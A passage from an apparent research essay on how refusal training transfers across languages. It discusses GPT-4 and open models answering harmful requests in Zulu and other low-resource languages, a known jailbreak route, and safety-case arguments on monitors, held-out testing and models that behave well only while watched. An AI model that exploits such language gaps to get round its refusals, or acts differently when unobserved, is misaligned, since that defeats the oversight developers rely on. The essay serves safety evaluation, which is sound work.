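−η (g_en · g_sw).

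Suppose the English gradient is (2, 1). If the Swahili gradient is (1, 0), their dot product is 2 and English training lowers the Swahili loss. If the Swahili gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and English training raises the loss. Miao and colleagues report that this effect is concentrated in the parameters that a language's safety pathways share with those of a high-resource language, and that the loss falls when the two gradients are aligned there. A developer with a small set of Swahili refusals could calculate the dot product before doing most of the English training. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation during training.

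Most of this work explains transfer that researchers had already measured, or concerns behavior other than refusal. It is hard to find published predictions of a model's unsafe rate in a particular language that were made before anyone tested the model in that language.

### A failure of competence or of disposition?

On one reading, English training gave the model a disposition to refuse any request it recognizes as harmful, in any language. On this view, the model answers harmful requests in Zulu because it doesn't recognize the harm, which is a failure of competence. It still has the disposition to refuse, just as sugar wrapped in plastic is still soluble even though it doesn't dissolve in water.

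On the other reading, the developer wanted a model disposed to refuse harmful requests, and a model that stops refusing them when the wording changes never had that disposition. Similarly, we wouldn't call a powder soluble in water if it dissolved in bottled water but not in tap water.

Refusal rates alone can't settle this. Let r be the share of harmful requests that a model recognizes as harmful, d the chance that it refuses a recognized request, and b the chance that it refuses one it hasn't recognized. Then

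refusal rate = r d + (1 − r) b.

The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, which is a reasonable guess for b. If the models recognized every harmful request in high-resource languages, d was 87.9% there, and two explanations fit the lower figure exactly. Either d stayed the same in low-resource languages and r fell to about 44%, or r stayed at 100% and d fell to 43.9%.

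Experiments on the models' activations give the competence reading its best support. When Ivanova removed the English refusal signal, compliance rose above 97% in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik as well as in English. The model had refused few Bashkir and Tajik requests to begin with, but those refusals evidently depended on the same signal. Strengthening the signal reduced compliance in Belarusian to 1%, so the model could refuse in that language when the signal was strong enough. Gemma-2-9B's results also fit this reading, since nearly all of its remaining failures were on requests that Aziz and colleagues' classifier had not detected as harmful.

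Qwen2.5-7B fits the competence reading much less well, because it often answered requests that the classifier had flagged. Grok is also a difficult case, because it was less safe in English than in Bengali, and it's hard to believe that it recognizes harm less well in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that forcing a smaller model, such as their 8B Llama, to answer in the user's language can make it less safe. The request is the same either way, so the problem seems to lie in how the model responds to the harm rather than in whether it can recognize it.

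To test the competence reading, researchers need a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Someone could defend the reading by saying that a model recognizes harm only when its internal signal is strong enough to cause a refusal, but then every failure to refuse would count as a failure of recognition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one such measure, a classifier trained on a model's activations for safe and unsafe English requests and applied unchanged to other languages. A simpler measure is to ask the model, in Zulu, whether answering a Zulu request would cause harm. Researchers could do the same in English, then compare how often the model refuses the requests it called harmful in each language. If the rates are equal, only recognition has failed. However, a classifier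 can find information that the model doesn't use, and a model may notice harm only when asked about it.

A training experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take an open model and train one copy to label Zulu requests as harmful or harmless, without showing it any refusals, and train a second copy on ordinary Zulu refusals. If the first copy then refused harmful requests about as often as the second, the disposition to refuse had already carried over, and the model had only failed to recognize harmful requests in Zulu. If the first copy labeled harmful requests correctly but still answered them, the disposition had not carried over.

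The readings also lead to different expectations about future models. If competence is the problem, the language gap should shrink as models get better at Zulu, even if developers add no Zulu refusals. If it isn't, models that are better at Zulu could give harmful answers that are more useful, as Wei and colleagues' account would suggest. The rate of unsafe answers in Zulu seems to have fallen since 2023, but the newer models may have had more safety data in Zulu. Judging by the evidence on open models, the right reading probably differs from one model to another.

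### How much one case can prove

GPT-4 is the best-known example of partial transfer and one of the hardest to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which languages its safety data included. Its refusals in Scots Gaelic might show that English training carried over, or OpenAI might have included some Gaelic. Even a few Gaelic examples could matter a lot. In *Generalization Analogies*, adding six examples of the new kind to a training set of 650 completely changed how the model generalized in most of the distribution shifts where the researchers tried it.

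OpenAI may also have used separate filters on GPT-4's inputs and outputs. If a filter that worked mainly in English caused some of the English refusals, part of the language gap came from the filter and not from GPT-4's dispositions.

It's also unclear what prediction the October results contradicted, because OpenAI had published no expected unsafe rate for other languages. If GPT-4 had answered 5% of the Zulu requests, some people would have called that successful transfer and others a fivefold increase over English. The actual Zulu rate of 53% counts as a failure by almost any standard, but it's less clear whether the 6.35% in Swahili does.

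Researchers also chose to test low-resource languages because, after Wei and colleagues' paper, they suspected that safety training would fail there. They have less reason to write papers about changes that make no difference, such as British instead of American spelling. So the language results show that refusals can fail to carry over, but we can't use them to estimate how often safety training fails when inputs change in other ways.

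Finally, a change of language is unusually easy to see and test. Anyone can list the languages a chatbot might receive, translate a few hundred requests, and read the answers in translation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes changes that are much harder to test. A model might behave well only while people can reliably judge its answers, or only until it has a real opportunity to cause harm. A developer can't test for either by translating requests, so even complete success across languages would be little evidence of how a model will behave in these cases.

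### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in six British industries already make them. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system can't cause a catastrophe.
- Control: safeguards around the system would stop it.
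- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it safe.

The claim that a model will refuse because it was trained to refuse is a trustworthiness argument. For Clymer and colleagues, such an argument requires the developer to show that the model behaved well wherever the tests were reliable and that it will keep doing so in use. They define distribution shift as a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. GPT-4 went through such a shift on release, from safety tests mostly in English to users writing in any language.

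The developer could try to close this gap by predicting how the model will generalize from patterns in similarly trained models. Clymer and colleagues consider such arguments practical but rate them as moderately strong at best, since the developer has to extend a pattern to situations where it can't collect data. For languages, it usually can collect data, so the argument can be stronger. The experience with low-resource languages suggests that the argument should include four things.

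The developer should list the languages in its safety data and the languages that users can write in. Any difference between the lists is easier to see if the claim "the model refuses harmful requests" is written as "the model refuses harmful requests in Zulu, although it saw no Zulu refusals." The developer can then narrow the gap by releasing the model in a few languages at a time. Clymer and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because failures become visible while they are still few. Staged release would require a reliable language detector, since users can type Zulu into a chatbot whether or not its developer supports Zulu. Speakers of low-resource languages would also have to wait longest for access.

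To measure how well safety training transfers, the developer should leave some languages out of it and test the model in them. Suppose the developer sends n requests in one of these languages and gets no harmful answers. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3 / n. With MultiJail's 315 requests, a perfect result is still compatible with an unsafe rate of almost 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 requests per language with no failures.

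Testing more requests doesn't make up for testing too few languages. By the same reasoning, even if the 16 held-out languages were chosen at random, a model that is safe in all of them could still be unsafe in up to 17% of other languages. In practice, test languages aren't chosen at random and tend to be those with good translation tools. The developer should therefore include languages unlike those in the training data. Apertus-8B, for example, had a low average rate across Neuwinger and colleagues' held-out languages but a much higher rate in Zulu.

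Good results on a few held-out languages are more convincing if the developer can explain why refusals should carry over to the others. *Generalization Analogies* shows that good results can mislead without such an explanation. The LLaMA reward model did well on US history questions after training on Python programming, which made it look as if it had learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. But reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient answer when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. They had learned something that usually went along with following instructions. A developer that attributes the transfer to shared safety pathways, for example, should show that disrupting those pathways weakens refusals in the held-out languages, and say which languages it expects to lack them.

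Knowing the mechanism also helps a developer judge whether its safeguards will fail together. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of English requests and a separate monitor misses 5% of those answers. If the failures are independent, 0.05% of requests produce a harmful answer that gets past the monitor. In Zulu, the model might fail on 53% of requests and a monitor trained on similar data might miss 60% of the harmful answers, in which case about 32% would. Clymer and colleagues warn about such correlated mistakes and suggest training the monitor on different data, which here would have to include Zulu.

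**The developer should write down the failure rate it expects before the test.** If OpenAI had predicted in March 2023 that GPT-4's unsafe rate would be below 2% in every language where it scored above 75% on MMLU, that would have meant at most six harmful answers in Swahili to Deng and colleagues' 315 requests. GPT-4 gave 20, so the prediction would have failed, and OpenAI would have known that its understanding of how refusals generalize was wrong. OpenAI had already machine-translated the MMLU questions, so translating a few hundred harmful requests would have added little work.

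Such predictions would also create a record of how well developers understand their own training. Clymer and colleagues propose testbeds for this, comparing them to the accuracy tests that aircraft navigation systems must pass. To test transfer across languages, an auditor could train several open models on refusals in different sets of languages and ask the developer to predict each model's unsafe rate in the remaining ones. Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of testbeds as moderate too, because the developer's own model might not generalize like the test models.
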